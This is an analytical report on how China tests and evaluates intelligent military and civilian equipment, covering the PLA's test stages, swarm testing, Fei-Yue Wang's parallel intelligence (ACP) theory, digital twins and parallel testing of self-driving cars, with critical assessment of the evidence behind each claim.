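# Parallel testing, digital twins and simulation-based evaluation of intelligent equipment in China

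## How China tests military equipment, and why learning systems are hard to test

Parallel testing, digital twins and simulation-based evaluation are ways of testing a machine partly in the physical world and partly on a computer. Chinese researchers and defence engineers propose them for intelligent equipment, meaning weapons, vehicles and command systems whose behaviour depends on learned or autonomous decision-making. The proposals draw on several lines of work. Parallel intelligence, a theory from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, combines artificial systems, computational experiments and parallel execution (ACP). A digital twin is a model of one object, updated with data from that object. A live-virtual-constructive (LVC) range brings together real crews using real equipment (live), people in simulators (virtual) and wholly simulated forces (constructive). Virtual-real testing is any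 test that mixes physical and simulated parts.

The most ambitious claim for these methods is that they can provide assurance about behaviour nobody specified in advance. Judging that claim requires knowing how China already tests military equipment and where learning systems cause problems for that testing. It also requires reading the literature carefully. Much of it describes designs, and Chinese military papers do not always make clear whether they present a proposal, a prototype with results or a documented practice, which are different kinds of evidence.

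### Who orders the tests and who runs them

China's military tests equipment and judges whether it is fit for service through an official process called 试验鉴定 (test and evaluation). The Central Military Commission, which commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA), has the highest authority over this process. Its chairman, Xi Jinping, signed the governing regulation, the 军队装备试验鉴定规定, which took effect on 10 February 2022. According to CGTN's *Xi signs order to promulgate regulations on military equipment experiment, assessment* (2022), the regulation is the "fundamental rule" of the field and has 56 articles in 11 chapters, covering the tasks, contents and management of testing. Grevatt (2022), writing for the defence publisher Janes, interpreted its purpose as making home-developed weapons more capable.

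Wang Changqin told PLA Daily (2019) that the military reforms created the Central Military Commission's Equipment Development Department to put equipment building under more unified leadership. Wang also described efforts to build a test and evaluation system that would ensure equipment suits real combat. The department also issues military standards, including *装备检验验收要求* (2023), which covers the related task of inspection and acceptance. Military representatives inspect equipment that the armed forces have ordered or sent for repair. A batch of vehicles could pass that inspection without anyone knowing whether the design works in battle.

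The services' own units, test ranges and academies run the trials. Bylines in the technical journals, a rough guide to which ones are involved, include numbered PLA units, the Army Academy of Armored Forces and the Air Force Engineering University.

### The three stages

Chinese engineers divide test and evaluation into the performance test (性能试验), the operational test (作战试验) and in-service assessment (在役考核). These names do not appear in Xinhua's announcement of the 2022 regulation, which CGTN carried. Military engineers' writings on each stage are better open evidence.

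In a performance test of an unmanned ground vehicle that must recognise and avoid obstacles, engineers measure the vehicle against technical requirements such as top speed, braking distance and the distance at which its sensors detect a fallen tree. They control the conditions, and each measurement either meets the requirement or misses it. In *Reflection on the digital transformation needs of equipment testing and appraisal*, Tang (2024) of PLA Unit 32200 rates Chinese testing of single weapon systems as relatively mature, but judges that current test work as a whole falls short of what the new system needs.

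An operational test checks whether the vehicle can do its job in combat. *国外电子战装备作战试验的发展及启示* (Wang, 2019), a study of how foreign forces test electronic warfare equipment, defines it as a trial against opposition in a near-combat environment that assesses how effective and suitable the equipment is for its mission. The vehicle might have to reach a supply point at dusk over broken ground while the other side lays smoke and jams its radio. Opposition matters in electronic warfare because a jammer's effectiveness depends on how the enemy responds. Operational testing is fairly new in China, at least for some equipment. *Analysis of operational test and case evaluation of USAF space equipment* describes it as a newly required and extremely difficult step for space systems, and draws lessons from American practice.

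In-service assessment begins once troops have the equipment. *Research on the Design Method of Equipment in Service Assessment Subjects* (Zhou, 2022) proposes that assessors should generally collect data from readiness work, training, exercises and maintenance instead of setting up separate trials. The method pairs each indicator, such as reliability or the fit between crew and machine, with an ordinary activity that provides the data. Zhou's worked example treats an infantry fighting vehicle's long-distance move during an exercise as an assessment item. One measure is the time the vehicle takes to get off a railway wagon, which differs between day and night. The example illustrates the method and does not record a completed assessment.

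Zhou also has to limit the number of runs, and does so with orthogonal design, a standard technique for choosing a small, balanced set of conditions. Four factors with three levels each make 3⁴ = 81 combinations. An orthogonal table needs only nine runs, arranged so that every pairing of levels from any two factors occurs exactly once. This assumes that the factors do not interact, so that darkness, for example, reduces performance as much in rain as in dry weather. Testers who want to measure interactions must give them their own columns in the table, which requires more runs. The assumption seems reasonable for driving off a railway wagon, but much less so for a camera and a neural network, which might work in darkness and in rain but mistake a reflection on a wet road at night for a solid object.

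### A gun's range and a learned rule

A gun has a fixed range for a given charge, barrel elevation, temperature and wind. The range changes smoothly with these conditions, in ways explained by physics, so an engineer can fire shots at a few well-chosen points and work out the rest. The enemy's tactics do not affect how the shell flies, and another gun built from the same drawings should perform much like the first.

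The vehicle's rule for avoiding obstacles has none of these advantages. Engineers trained it on examples, and nobody wrote down the function it computes. Its output depends on the situation and can change abruptly. For example, a slight change of light can make the vehicle mistake a bush it could drive through for a rock it must go round. The output also depends on the opponent, who may notice that the vehicle halts for anything shaped like a person and set out dummies. Finally, it depends on the software version. If one version completes 300 independent runs without a collision, the testers can be about 95 per cent confident that its collision rate, in the conditions they sampled, is below 1 per cent. If the engineers retrain the network the following week, that figure applies to the old version. They may have good reasons to think the new one is similar, but those reasons need evidence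 too.

Physical trials are slow, so testers use simulation, in which a computer model stands in for the vehicle, its surroundings or both, and plays events forward in time. Each run needs a scenario, which is one situation described in enough detail to run, including its terrain, weather, obstacles, opponent and task. The scenario space is the set of all situations that testers can describe and sample, and it grows quickly with the number of factors. Ten factors with five levels each give 5¹⁰ scenarios, or about 9.8 million. At ten minutes per scenario, one physical vehicle would take about 186 years to drive them all.

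Fast computers help a great deal with that number, but not with factors that nobody listed. If the programme describes obstacles as rocks, trees, walls and ditches, then a loose camouflage net blowing across the track is outside the scenario space, and more runs will not include it. The vehicle's response to the net is unspecified behaviour, meaning what a system does in situations that its requirements and test plan did not describe.

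A separate difficulty is the sim-to-real gap, the difference between what happens in simulation and in the matching real situation. For example, a simulated vehicle brakes on mud and stops two metres short of a rock, but the real one slides into the rock because the model overestimated the tyres' grip. A better model of mud would fix this error because the test plan already included the situation, but it would not have added the net to the plan. The two problems are easy to confuse, and a programme can substantially narrow the sim-to-real gap without reducing unspecified behaviour.

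### Swarms

Groups of machines are even harder to test. In *Review on Evaluation and Theoretical Methods of Unmanned Swarm Test*, a survey from the Air Force Engineering University, Liang, Hou and colleagues (2020) argue that swarms go well beyond what older test methods can handle. They define a swarm as a group of drones that organise themselves and, by cooperating, gain abilities that no single drone has or markedly change the abilities they already had. This effect, usually called emergence, makes it unreliable to test the parts and add up the results. Liang and colleagues conclude that testers must evaluate the whole swarm, in motion and against an opponent.

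The review adds two difficulties from American military thinking. First, the range of inputs to an AI algorithm is too large for anyone to trace every path from input to output, so testers can neither reliably predict what the system will do nor explain it afterwards. Second, methods built on information theory and control theory were not designed to assess a mixed swarm, whose members may cooperate, compete and learn from one another. The review argues for all of this but contains no experiment in which an older method passed a swarm that later failed. The argument is still persuasive, because the difficulty follows from what a swarm is meant to do.

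The review does contain some mathematics, and it shows how far the methods had come. To judge how well a swarm's communication network survives losses, the team gives each drone *i* a share of influence, *Sᵢ*, based on how many links it has and how much the network's efficiency falls when it disappears. The score for the network is the entropy

*D = −Σ Sᵢ ln Sᵢ*

which is high when influence is spread evenly, so that no small group of drones is critical. The team generated two random networks of 100 simulated drones, which scored 4.4094 and 4.4863. The higher-scoring network held together better under both random and deliberate attack. That is a result, though a thin one: it compares a single pair of networks, and both scores lie close to the highest possible value for 100 drones, ln 100 or about 4.605. It also concerns which drones can reach each other, and leaves open what they decide to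 do.

To test decision-making, the team proposes a formula that scores a search algorithm partly by comparing the total distance the drones fly with the theoretical best. A tester can calculate that best distance for a search task the tester designed, but it is hard to see how anyone could know it against an enemy who moves and deceives. The formula is probably less useful than the review's stated aim, which is to find out when an algorithm works, when it does not, and which inputs make it fail. The team suggests choosing indicators first, then building a dataset of real and simulated scenes, running simulated trials in extreme conditions, and finally carrying out operational tests.

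Liang and colleagues found that China had no theory of simulation-based swarm testing, hardly any standards, no general test environment and no accepted way to evaluate how well a swarm cooperates in combat. Chinese teams had flown swarms, but they tended to build a separate test set-up for each application, which duplicated a good deal of work.

### What Chinese experts report, and how far to trust it

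That view came from one team in 2020. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) draws on a wider sample. Bresnick, working at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of the 59, defence-industry researchers 16 and academics at civilian universities 12.

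Some of these experts argue that a full evaluation of an autonomous weapon is impossible because nobody can test it in every possible scenario. Others complain that trials are expensive or unsafe, that China lacks standards for testing AI-enabled systems, and that there is no easy way to measure how intelligent a system is. They say the standardisation of intelligent weapons is still at an early stage. Their remedies include standard datasets for testing AI-enabled missiles and dedicated sites for unmanned equipment. The articles also describe a version of the sim-to-real gap that arises from exercises rather than simulators. China has not fought a war in over four decades, and its exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat, so a system trained on exercise data may behave differently in battle.

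*Standardization Practice of Test Data Exchange and Sharing of Aviation Equipment* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2023) documents a case from inside the PLA that illustrates the complaint about standards. The team, several of whom were from Unit 95910, had a large store of trial data on one type of equipment but could not share it properly. Nobody had settled which data to share or with whom, the coding was irregular, and there were no interface rules for online exchange. The team wrote standards and built a platform for that one type. Before anyone can check a simulation against past trials, the records have to be findable and mean the same thing to both parties.

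Experts disagree about the cost of simulation. Some of the articles in Bresnick's sample describe it as slow and expensive. In *Digital equipment testing in the context of IT-based warfare*, Zhong, Zhang and Wu (2024), from Unit 63966, describe a digital platform they built for the operational test of one piece of equipment. They repeated a cycle of modelling, testing and verification to make the model more believable, and report that the platform took less time and money than live trials. Both sides may be right, since building a trustworthy model can be expensive even if each later run on it costs almost nothing.

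Open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, so Bresnick treats a recommendation as a sign that something is lacking. This is sensible but not fully reliable, because an engineer might recommend a new test centre in order to run it. Bresnick does caution that these authors may not know of the PLA's latest work, or may not be free to discuss it.

RAND's more recent review has the same problem. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, covered more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 PLA-related journals and newspapers. They warn that findings in academic journals may not represent what the PLA does in practice. They found reports of actual use of AI in logistics and in education and simulation-based training, but only conceptual discussion of collaboration among several autonomous agents,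 the ability that worried the swarm testers in 2020, with no concrete applications or published outcomes.

Secrecy could explain some of that silence. Unmanned forces appeared in the September 2025 military parade, which shows that the hardware exists but not how anyone tested its decisions. PLA Daily's *联教联训勇蹚试飞新路* (July 2026) also described an air force unit whose test pilots work with specialists from the Air Force Engineering University on combat teaming between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

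## Parallel intelligence: artificial systems, computational experiments and parallel execution

The theory behind parallel testing grew out of work on traffic, factories and social systems. Fei-Yue Wang, a control engineer at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation in Beijing, proposed the theory's method in 2004. It is called ACP, for artificial systems, computational experiments and parallel execution. Engineers build one or more artificial systems on a computer, run planned experiments on them, and then run the real and artificial systems side by side so that each corrects the other. The real system and its artificial counterparts make up a parallel system.

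Parallel control enlarges a problem by adding a virtual system to the real one. *Parallel Control* (Wang, 2013) distinguishes this from parallel computing, which divides a problem into pieces and solves them at the same time. Wang took this counterintuitive approach because of the kind of system he had in mind.

### Systems that react to a forecast

Wang distinguishes Newton systems, which obey fixed laws, from Merton systems, in which a prediction can change the behaviour it predicts. A forecast of where a shell will land has no effect on its flight, but a forecast of heavy traffic on a bridge may well change the traffic, because drivers hear it and take another route. Merton systems are named after Robert K. Merton, the American sociologist who described the self-fulfilling prophecy, such as a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail, which makes depositors withdraw their money until it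 does.

Some invented numbers show the difficulty. Suppose 1,000 cars an hour would cross the bridge if nobody published a forecast, and that for every two cars by which the forecast exceeds 600, one driver takes another road. If the forecast is *f*, the number of cars that actually cross is

*n = 1000 − (f − 600)/2*

A forecast of 1,000 cars turns out wrong because drivers believe it and only 800 come. A forecaster who knew the drivers' rule could set *n* equal to *f* and correctly forecast about 867. In practice, the forecaster has to estimate the rule from past behaviour, and the estimate goes out of date as drivers change how they respond. For example, drivers who get stuck on the other road today may ignore the forecast tomorrow.

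The modelling gap is Wang's term for the distance between a model and the system it represents. *Parallel Philosophy* (Wang, 2021) describes model and reality as almost identical for simple Newton systems and as nearly two separate worlds for complex Merton systems. The gap widens in what Wang calls a cyber-physical-social system, which combines computers and networks, physical machinery, and people with their beliefs and relationships. *Steps toward Parallel Intelligence* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2016) presents ACP as a way to bridge this gap.

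In the 2013 paper, Wang makes the stronger claim that, with any finite resources, nobody can fully determine a complex system's behaviour by studying its parts separately, or fully predict it over a wide range of times and places. He concludes that the science of such systems can establish only what is possible, not how probable it is. This is awkward for military testers, who usually want a probability, such as a collision rate below 1 per cent.

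Intelligent equipment has features of both kinds of system. An unmanned vehicle's brakes obey fixed physical laws, but an enemy who learns that the vehicle stops for dummies will set out more of them. Wang's approach allows for such mixtures, and the artificial system becomes less like an equation and more like a society as the human part grows.

### The three steps in a city's traffic

Traffic was the first application of parallel control. Wang says this was because agencies did not share their traffic data and existing control systems relied on past traffic without accounting for its causes.

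The work begins with an artificial transportation system, in which programmers create simulated residents and give them reasons to travel. The program calculates traffic from the district's population, the location of its shops, and the times at which offices and schools close. *Computational Experiments Meet Large Language Model Based Agents* (2024), a survey, identifies this approach, called agent-based modelling, as the usual way to build artificial societies. Any traffic jams result from many simulated people setting out at once, rather than being written into the program. This method gets round the shortage of traffic data but requires many assumptions about how people behave.

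Engineers then use the artificial district as a laboratory. *Parallel intelligence in three decades* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) adopts three principles from the statistician Ronald Fisher for these computational experiments: replication, randomisation and blocking. Engineers might compare three plans for the traffic lights on dry and wet evenings, running each combination 20 times, for 120 runs in all. Repeating the runs (replication) shows how much of a plan's success was luck. Drawing the simulated drivers' departure times at random (randomisation) stops the engineers from accidentally favouring one plan. Comparing the plans separately for dry and wet evenings (blocking) separates the effect of rain from the effect of the lights.

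In parallel execution, the engineers install the best plan and keep the artificial district running. If the artificial district predicts 900 cars an hour at a junction and the sensors count 1,050, the engineers can retime the real lights or decide that the artificial drivers are wrong and change them. They also feed the current state of the real district into new artificial runs and repeat the cycle. Wang estimated that many other researchers had completed about one and a half of the three steps, because they built models and did some experiments but did not connect the results to a running system.

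Choosing between retiming the lights and changing the model is hard, and ACP has no general rule for it. Someone has to find out whether the extra 150 cars come from, say, a football match, a broken sensor or a mistaken assumption about when people leave work.

Wang's team built such systems, starting with the first version of its traffic management system, PtMS, in 2006. By the third version, in 2009, the system had separate programs for artificial traffic, operator training, experiments and control. Guangzhou used the fourth to help manage taxis and rapid-transit buses during the 2010 Asian Games. Wang and colleagues also report that a project in Taicang raised average vehicle speeds and that one in Qingdao improved traffic and saved money on road building. These are working deployments, which much of the military literature lacks. But both accounts come from the developers, and neither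 includes before-and-after figures or a comparison with an ordinary upgrade of the traffic lights.

Engineers at a petrochemical plant in Maoming had good models of the chemistry but no way to judge the plant's management rules, so from 2005 Wang's team built an artificial ethylene plant that included simulated workers. A program that assessed staff performance saved managers nearly an hour of meetings a day, and Wang credits the team's systems with more than 100 million yuan of extra net profit in a year. The plant was also expanding production at about that time, so it is difficult to say how much of the extra profit came from the software.

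Mining is a case closer to intelligent equipment. *Autonomous mining through cooperative driving and operations enabled by parallel intelligence* reports long-term use of a parallel system at the Yimin open-pit mine in Inner Mongolia, where it runs around the clock with efficiency comparable to that of human operators. The system's developers treat this as initial proof that the approach is feasible. That seems a fair assessment, since driving in an open-pit mine is demanding but does not test the system against an adversary trying to deceive it.

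### A plausible world or a faithful copy

An ordinary simulation is supposed to copy a real system faithfully, so a sim-to-real gap is a flaw. An artificial system in ACP may only need to be a plausible alternative world where people behave as they might. Wang's rule is to simulate when there is something real to copy and to run computational experiments when there is not. He thinks a true model of human behaviour is difficult or impossible to build, so engineers have to invent an artificial one. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Embedded Game for the Optimization of Building Energy Control* (2019) describes computational experiments as a "sub-optimal" substitute for cases where simulation is not feasible.

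Plausibility is a weaker standard but still a useful one, because engineers can build several artificial cities with different assumptions about how drivers respond to a forecast. A traffic plan that works in nearly all of them is safer than one that works only in the city the engineers prefer. Wang's scheme explicitly allows one real system to run alongside many artificial ones, including an ideal version, an emergency version and a training version.

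In parallel control, he also wants engineers to make the real system approach the artificial one, whereas in conventional control they adjust the model until it resembles the real process. If an artificial city has shorter queues, for example, traffic managers try to steer the real city towards it.

That makes sense for managing traffic but causes trouble for testing. A test is meant to find out what a vehicle does, including things its designers would prefer it not to do. If the real and artificial vehicles behave differently, testers will blame the real one if they treat the artificial one as a target, but will blame the model if they treat it as a copy. Engineers who use ACP for test and evaluation therefore need to decide in advance which parts of the model to copy from reality and which to invent. For an unmanned vehicle, they should copy the grip of its tyres but will probably have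 to invent the enemy's future tactics.

The artificial system must meet different requirements in each of ACP's three modes of use. For learning and training, it can differ considerably from the real system and need not run alongside it. For experiment and evaluation, the two systems must exchange some information. For management and control, they run together in real time, and Wang and colleagues accept that the artificial system must then reproduce physical behaviour with high accuracy, as a digital twin does.

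### Digital quadruplets

Wang and four co-authors later applied the scheme to individual cars. *Defining Digital Quadruplets in the Cyber-Physical-Social Space for Parallel Driving* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2020) describes a real vehicle with three virtual companions, called its "guardian angels", which together with the vehicle make up the digital quadruplets. A companion paper, *Digital Quadruplets for Cyber-Physical-Social Systems based Parallel Driving* (2020), also derives the idea from ACP.

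The descriptive vehicle is a model of the real car and its driver. It has one function, *F*, for the state *s* that an action leads to, and another, *P*, for the action *a* to take in a given state. Training looks for a pair of functions that agree with each other, so that the differences

*|s − F(P(s))|* and *|a − P(F(a))|*

are as small as possible, while limiting how far either function may depart from observed driving. That limit is what ties the model to the world. Without it, a descriptive vehicle could be perfectly consistent with itself and still be wrong about how a car brakes on mud.

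The predictive vehicle covers what might happen next. Engineers run many versions of it through different situations, including emergencies and extreme weather, and compare the predicted costs of different actions. In one of the team's examples, the probability of moving from state *i* to state *j* is

*pᵢⱼ = Mᵢⱼ / Mᵢ*

where *Mᵢ* counts how often the car left state *i* and *Mᵢⱼ* counts how often it went to *j*. If the records show a car at 40 kilometres an hour 200 times, and it was at 35 a second later on 30 of those occasions, the probability is 0.15. Repeated multiplication of the full table of probabilities looks several steps ahead.

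This formula gives zero probability to any one-step change that never appears in the records. Looking several steps ahead can join recorded changes into new sequences, but it cannot lead to a state that the car never entered in the records. To make the categories less coarse, the team uses fuzzy encoding, which lets a speed of 37 belong partly to the 35 group and partly to the 40 group. This fills in the spaces between familiar states but does not add kinds of events that the records lack.

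The prescriptive vehicle determines whether a control policy learned in the artificial world is fit to use on the real car. It also handles communication between the virtual vehicles, the real one and the people involved. To judge whether a policy is fit, Liu and colleagues suggest learning methods that take account of safety, behaviour and the situation. This check matters because an error in the descriptive vehicle can carry through the predictive one and reach the road unless the prescriptive vehicle stops it.

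The names have since spread beyond cars. *Conversational Crowdsensing* (2024) uses descriptive, predictive and prescriptive intelligence as more abstract names for the three steps of ACP. The quadruplets are best read as a proposal with worked-out components. An alliance of parallel-driving researchers held a road demonstration at a 2018 conference that included remote monitoring, obstacle avoidance and emergency takeover of a car. This demonstrated remote supervision, but it is not evidence that the predictive vehicles predicted anything well.

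### From traffic to the defence university

Wang traces the ideas behind ACP to systems thinking with roots in Chinese defence science. He builds on a 1990 paper in which the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen and two colleagues proposed a way to study "open complex giant systems". In the 1990s Wang began working on what he first called cyber-social-physical systems, which he renamed cyber-physical-social systems in 2010. The phrase "parallel intelligence" came into formal use only in 2016, so histories of the field that span three decades include work that predates the term.

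From 2004, Wang promoted research on social computing, centred on a programme named 天盾 (Sky Shield) that used openly available information to support decisions on counterterrorism and social stability. He describes an "artificial al-Qaeda" that included an artificial bin Laden. Programmers could enter the real man's known preferences and let the program search the web for news. Researchers could then invent an event and watch the artificial group react. The example illustrates a plausible alternative world, but Wang does not report comparing the group's reactions with those of the real organisation.

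The clearest institutional tie to the military is with the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) in Changsha, the PLA's main science and engineering university. According to Fei-Yue Wang's curriculum vitae, he directed its Research Center of Computational Experiments and Parallel Systems from 2010 to 2015. He was also founding editor-in-chief of China's *Journal of Command and Control* from 2015 to 2021. His list of projects includes one from 2012 to 2015 on command and control, computational experiments, parallel systems and parallel testing, with a budget of 4.7 billion yuan and a funder identified only as "DRF". That is nearly a hundred times the 48 million yuan he lists for a six-year Ministry of Science and Technology project on complex systems, so the figure may be the budget of a much larger programme, or a mistake. The entry shows that Wang was working on parallel testing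 in a command-and-control setting by 2012, but it does not show what the project built.

Researchers at NUDT also published on ACP in those years, sometimes on non-military subjects. *Artificial Societies, Computational Experiments, and Parallel Systems* (Wen, Yuan and Li, 2013) uses ACP to build MacroEconSim, a platform for experiments on whole economies, and illustrates it with a case study of inflation.

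The connection continued after Wang's directorship ended. He and 12 co-authors dedicated a joint review, *Toward parallel intelligence* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), to NUDT for its seventieth anniversary. The review surveys two decades of applications and describes parallel intelligence as a cycle that creates data, acquires knowledge and refines the real system. A Chinese-language history from the same year, *Parallel Intelligence and CPSS in 30 Years* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), includes "parallel military systems" among its eight fields of application. One of its co-authors, Liu Zhongmin of the North Automatic Control Technology Institute, works on validating and certifying intelligent systems, especially heavy machinery.

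All this helps explain how the vocabulary reached defence engineers, but it is much weaker evidence that the PLA tests equipment this way. *Digital Parallel Battlefield* (2025), a defence-industry review by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, found that the field still lacked a unified theory and that its technical standards lagged behind.

### What could be shown false

Wang borrows from the philosopher Karl Popper the idea that reality consists of physical, mental and artificial worlds. Popper is better known for the view that a scientific theory must be open to being proved wrong by observation. No observation would obviously prove ACP as a whole wrong, because it is a procedure in which users correct either the real or the artificial system when the two disagree, and then continue.

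Claims about particular uses of ACP can be tested, such as the claim that the parallel system made traffic in Taicang move faster. But adjusting real traffic to match the model's predictions can make the model look more accurate than it is. If the artificial district predicts 900 cars an hour at a junction, and engineers then adjust the lights until 900 cars pass, the agreement shows that they can control the junction. It is only weak evidence that the artificial drivers resemble real ones. A fairer test would turn the parallel system off on randomly chosen days and compare the results, or compare the system with a good conventional controller.

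Wang notes that experiments on systems that contain people may cost too much, break the law or endanger lives, and that their conditions are never quite the same twice. Yet science requires experiments that others can repeat. He calls this a paradox and argues that computational experiments resolve it to some extent, because researchers can control, observe and repeat them. Yang and colleagues similarly claim that ACP makes Merton systems testable, computable and verifiable.

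This is a reasonable argument for running the experiments, but a weak one for believing their results. A program started with the same random numbers gives the same answer every time, whether or not its assumptions are true. Repetition can reveal a programming error or show how far a result depends on chance, but only a comparison with something outside the program can show that the simulated people behave like real ones. The 2024 survey of computational experiments acknowledges this need by making verification the last of five steps, after building the artificial society, constructing the experimental system, designing the experiments and analysing them.

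In 2013, Wang wrote that after more than ten years of work, parallel control was still at an early stage and its effectiveness and practicality needed deeper testing. By 2024, he and his co-authors were calling parallel intelligence a "mature and comprehensive theory". Its applications had multiplied by then, but that is better evidence that engineers find the framework useful than that its artificial societies are accurate.

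The most important claim for intelligent equipment is in the 2021 essay, where Wang argues that a system can make its mistakes in the artificial world and apply the lessons in the real one. He argues that this would largely eliminate "black swans", or unexpected shocks, by turning rare events into routine ones. As evidence, he cites 12 years of a Chinese competition for driverless cars, supported by parallel testing.

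The claim has some merit. Simulated drivers who follow simple rules can block a junction in a way that no programmer planned, so an artificial world can produce events its makers did not expect. But it can produce only what its rules and components allow, which excludes a camouflage net that nobody modelled. Researchers could test the claim by withholding records of real accidents from the people who build the artificial world, then counting how many of those accidents it had already produced.

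Wang's own plans for industry also allow for unforeseen events. Wang and colleagues propose that machines should normally run by themselves under predefined orders. When something undefined happens, human experts help remotely, and if that fails, they travel to the site.

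## Parallel testing of intelligent vehicles

Parallel testing applies ACP to judging whether a vehicle can drive itself. Testers run real trials on a track and virtual trials on a computer, use each to correct the other, and repeat the cycle, which also produces new test tasks. Chinese researchers developed the method for civilian cars, and military proposals borrow from their work. Civilian studies also contain better measurements than the military literature, although the most impressive ones come from a rival method.

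### Scenarios, tasks and abilities

There are two common ways to test a self-driving car. In scenario-based testing, testers put the car in a situation, such as a busy junction, and see whether it gets through. In functionality-based testing, they check one ability at a time, such as reading a speed sign. Li Li of Tsinghua University, Fei-Yue Wang and three colleagues argued in *Intelligence testing for autonomous vehicles* (2016) that both have shortcomings, and proposed a framework to combine their benefits.

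A car can pass every separate check and still fail at a junction where it has to do five things in three seconds. A scenario test would catch that failure, but a pass-or-fail result does not show its cause. In *Augmenting Scenario Description Languages for Intelligence Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, Tang, Bruto da Costa and colleagues (2024) point out that a perception error in one frame can spread through the software and cause a collision half a minute later. A pass may also be weak evidence of the car's ability, because the car may have passed by luck.

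The 2016 framework uses a semantic diagram that links each scenario to its tasks and each task to the abilities it requires. Tang and colleagues, at the University of Warwick, use a similar scheme. They call the smallest abilities function atoms, such as detecting an object, recognising what it is, predicting its path and braking.

In an unprotected left turn, for example, where traffic drives on the right, the car must cross the path of oncoming vehicles without a green arrow giving it priority. The car's tasks include obeying the signal, giving way to oncoming cars and watching for people on the crossing. To give way, it has to detect an oncoming car, recognise it, predict when it will reach the junction, and decide whether to go.

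Suppose the oncoming car is 60 metres away and travelling at 15 metres a second. It will arrive in four seconds and the turn takes five, so the test car should wait. If the test car goes and causes a collision, the testers can look for the reason in its logs. If it detected the other car only at 20 metres, the fault is in perception. If it detected the other car at once but predicted that it would arrive in seven seconds, the fault is in prediction. If it predicted four seconds and went anyway, the fault is in the decision.

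Tang and colleagues propose writing such checks into the scenario itself by attaching deadlines to the abilities. In their worked example, another car cuts in and a pedestrian steps into the road. The test car must detect the other car within 0.2 seconds of the start, recognise it as a vehicle within a further 0.1 seconds, and predict its lane change within 0.5 seconds of the manoeuvre starting. Deadlines like these would also expose a lucky pass at the junction, where the test car never noticed the oncoming vehicle but the other driver braked.

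Testers can also start from an ability and work back to the scenarios that test it. If they want more evidence about prediction, for example, they look for tasks that depend on it and create harder versions, such as one in which an oncoming car signals a turn but drives straight on.

All this requires logs that record each ability separately. Some cars use a single neural network to turn camera images directly into steering commands, and it may have no internal signal that corresponds to recognition. People also write the list of abilities, and they may leave one out. Li's team reports that the framework gave a quantitative measure of a car's intelligence in experiments, but any such score depends on the tasks the testers chose.

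Li and Wang later co-wrote a survey, *Milestones in Autonomous Driving and Intelligent Vehicles Part I* (2023), which divides testing into three levels. A function test checks one output under fixed conditions, for example whether a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, gets more than three points back from a one-metre-square object 200 metres away. A performance test covers a range of inputs and conditions. An intelligence test checks whether the car behaves sensibly in broader and more abstract situations. According to the survey, scenarios written by experts do not yet test this third level efficiently or reliably, because testing a car this way requires too many of them.

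### The closed loop

Parallel testing tries to get round this by letting the results of earlier trials shape later ones. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Parallel testing of vehicle intelligence via virtual-real interaction*, presented a "self-driven closed-loop" system for the purpose. Applied to the left turn, with invented numbers, the loop might go like this:

1. Engineers describe the task and its ranges. Oncoming cars travel at 5 to 20 metres a second, they start 20 to 120 metres away, and a parked van may block the view.
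2. A program picks values from those ranges and runs 10,000 virtual turns.
3. The program selects the hard ones. It drops 9,000 turns that any competent car would complete, and a few in which no car could have avoided a collision.
4. Testers run 40 of the remaining trials on a track, with the real car facing simulated traffic.
5. They send the measurements back to the simulator. The real car took 5.6 seconds to turn, while the virtual one took 5.0.
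6. They correct the virtual car, which changes some earlier passes into failures. They also revise the tasks. If the real car hesitated behind the van, for example, they add turns with other kinds of obstruction.

The cycle then starts again with the new tasks. A more conventional programme would simulate first and confirm the result on the track, so the track trials would influence the test plan much less. *How Simulation Helps Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Li et al., 2023) traces the idea to Wang's earlier work on parallel driving, in which a real test ground and a virtual one develop together through "cyclic updating". It credits the 2019 paper with completing the framework, and emphasises its real-time data exchange and variety of scenarios.

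Choosing the hard trials is difficult. If testers use all 40 track trials on the van, they will learn a lot about hidden cars but nothing about cyclists, and if they spread the trials evenly, they will waste many of them on turns the car handles well. The 2023 survey treats these as two separate research problems, finding difficult scenarios quickly and covering as many as possible, and says that nobody has worked out how to balance them. *A Theoretical Foundation of Intelligence Testing and Its Application for Intelligent Vehicles* studies how testing efficiency depends on the number of sampled scenarios.

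There is little evidence that the loop works better than other methods. The abstract of the 2019 paper says that the system runs more challenging tests and so accelerates evaluation and development, but gives no figure for the speedup. In a convincing comparison, two groups would have the same car and the same track time, with one using the loop and the other picking trials at random. The comparison would measure how many distinct faults each group found, and how many faults both groups missed that later appeared on the road. Neither the abstract nor Hu and colleagues' account of the system mentions such a comparison. Hu and colleagues also say that the field still needs a way to quantify the sim-to-real gap. Without one, it is hard to tell whether updates to the virtual car bring it closer to the real one.

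*Digital Quadruplets for Cyber-Physical-Social Systems based Parallel Driving* describes a related system that was run in Changshu, Jiangsu province. People drove several real cars while virtual vehicles learned from their driving, and the team then compared the speed and steering commands of the real and virtual vehicles. The virtual vehicles took longer because of waiting time. The trial is evidence that the connection between real and virtual cars worked, but it was designed to guide drivers, and the team did not measure how well the connection could be used to find faults.

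More recent Chinese work extends the framework to training. In *An Intelligent Architecture for Cognitive Autonomous Driving Based on Parallel Testing*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose a space where a car would be trained, tested and evaluated so that it could move from perceiving its surroundings to reasoning about them. They present the benefits as expectations.

### Dense reinforcement learning

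When testers select hard trials, the results also do not show how often the car would fail in ordinary use. A car that fails 10 of its 40 track trials will not necessarily fail a quarter of its left turns on the road. Testers could avoid this problem by driving in ordinary traffic, but crashes there are rare. American drivers average about 1.9 crashes per million miles, so testers would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, perhaps hundreds of billions, to show that a self-driving car is as safe.

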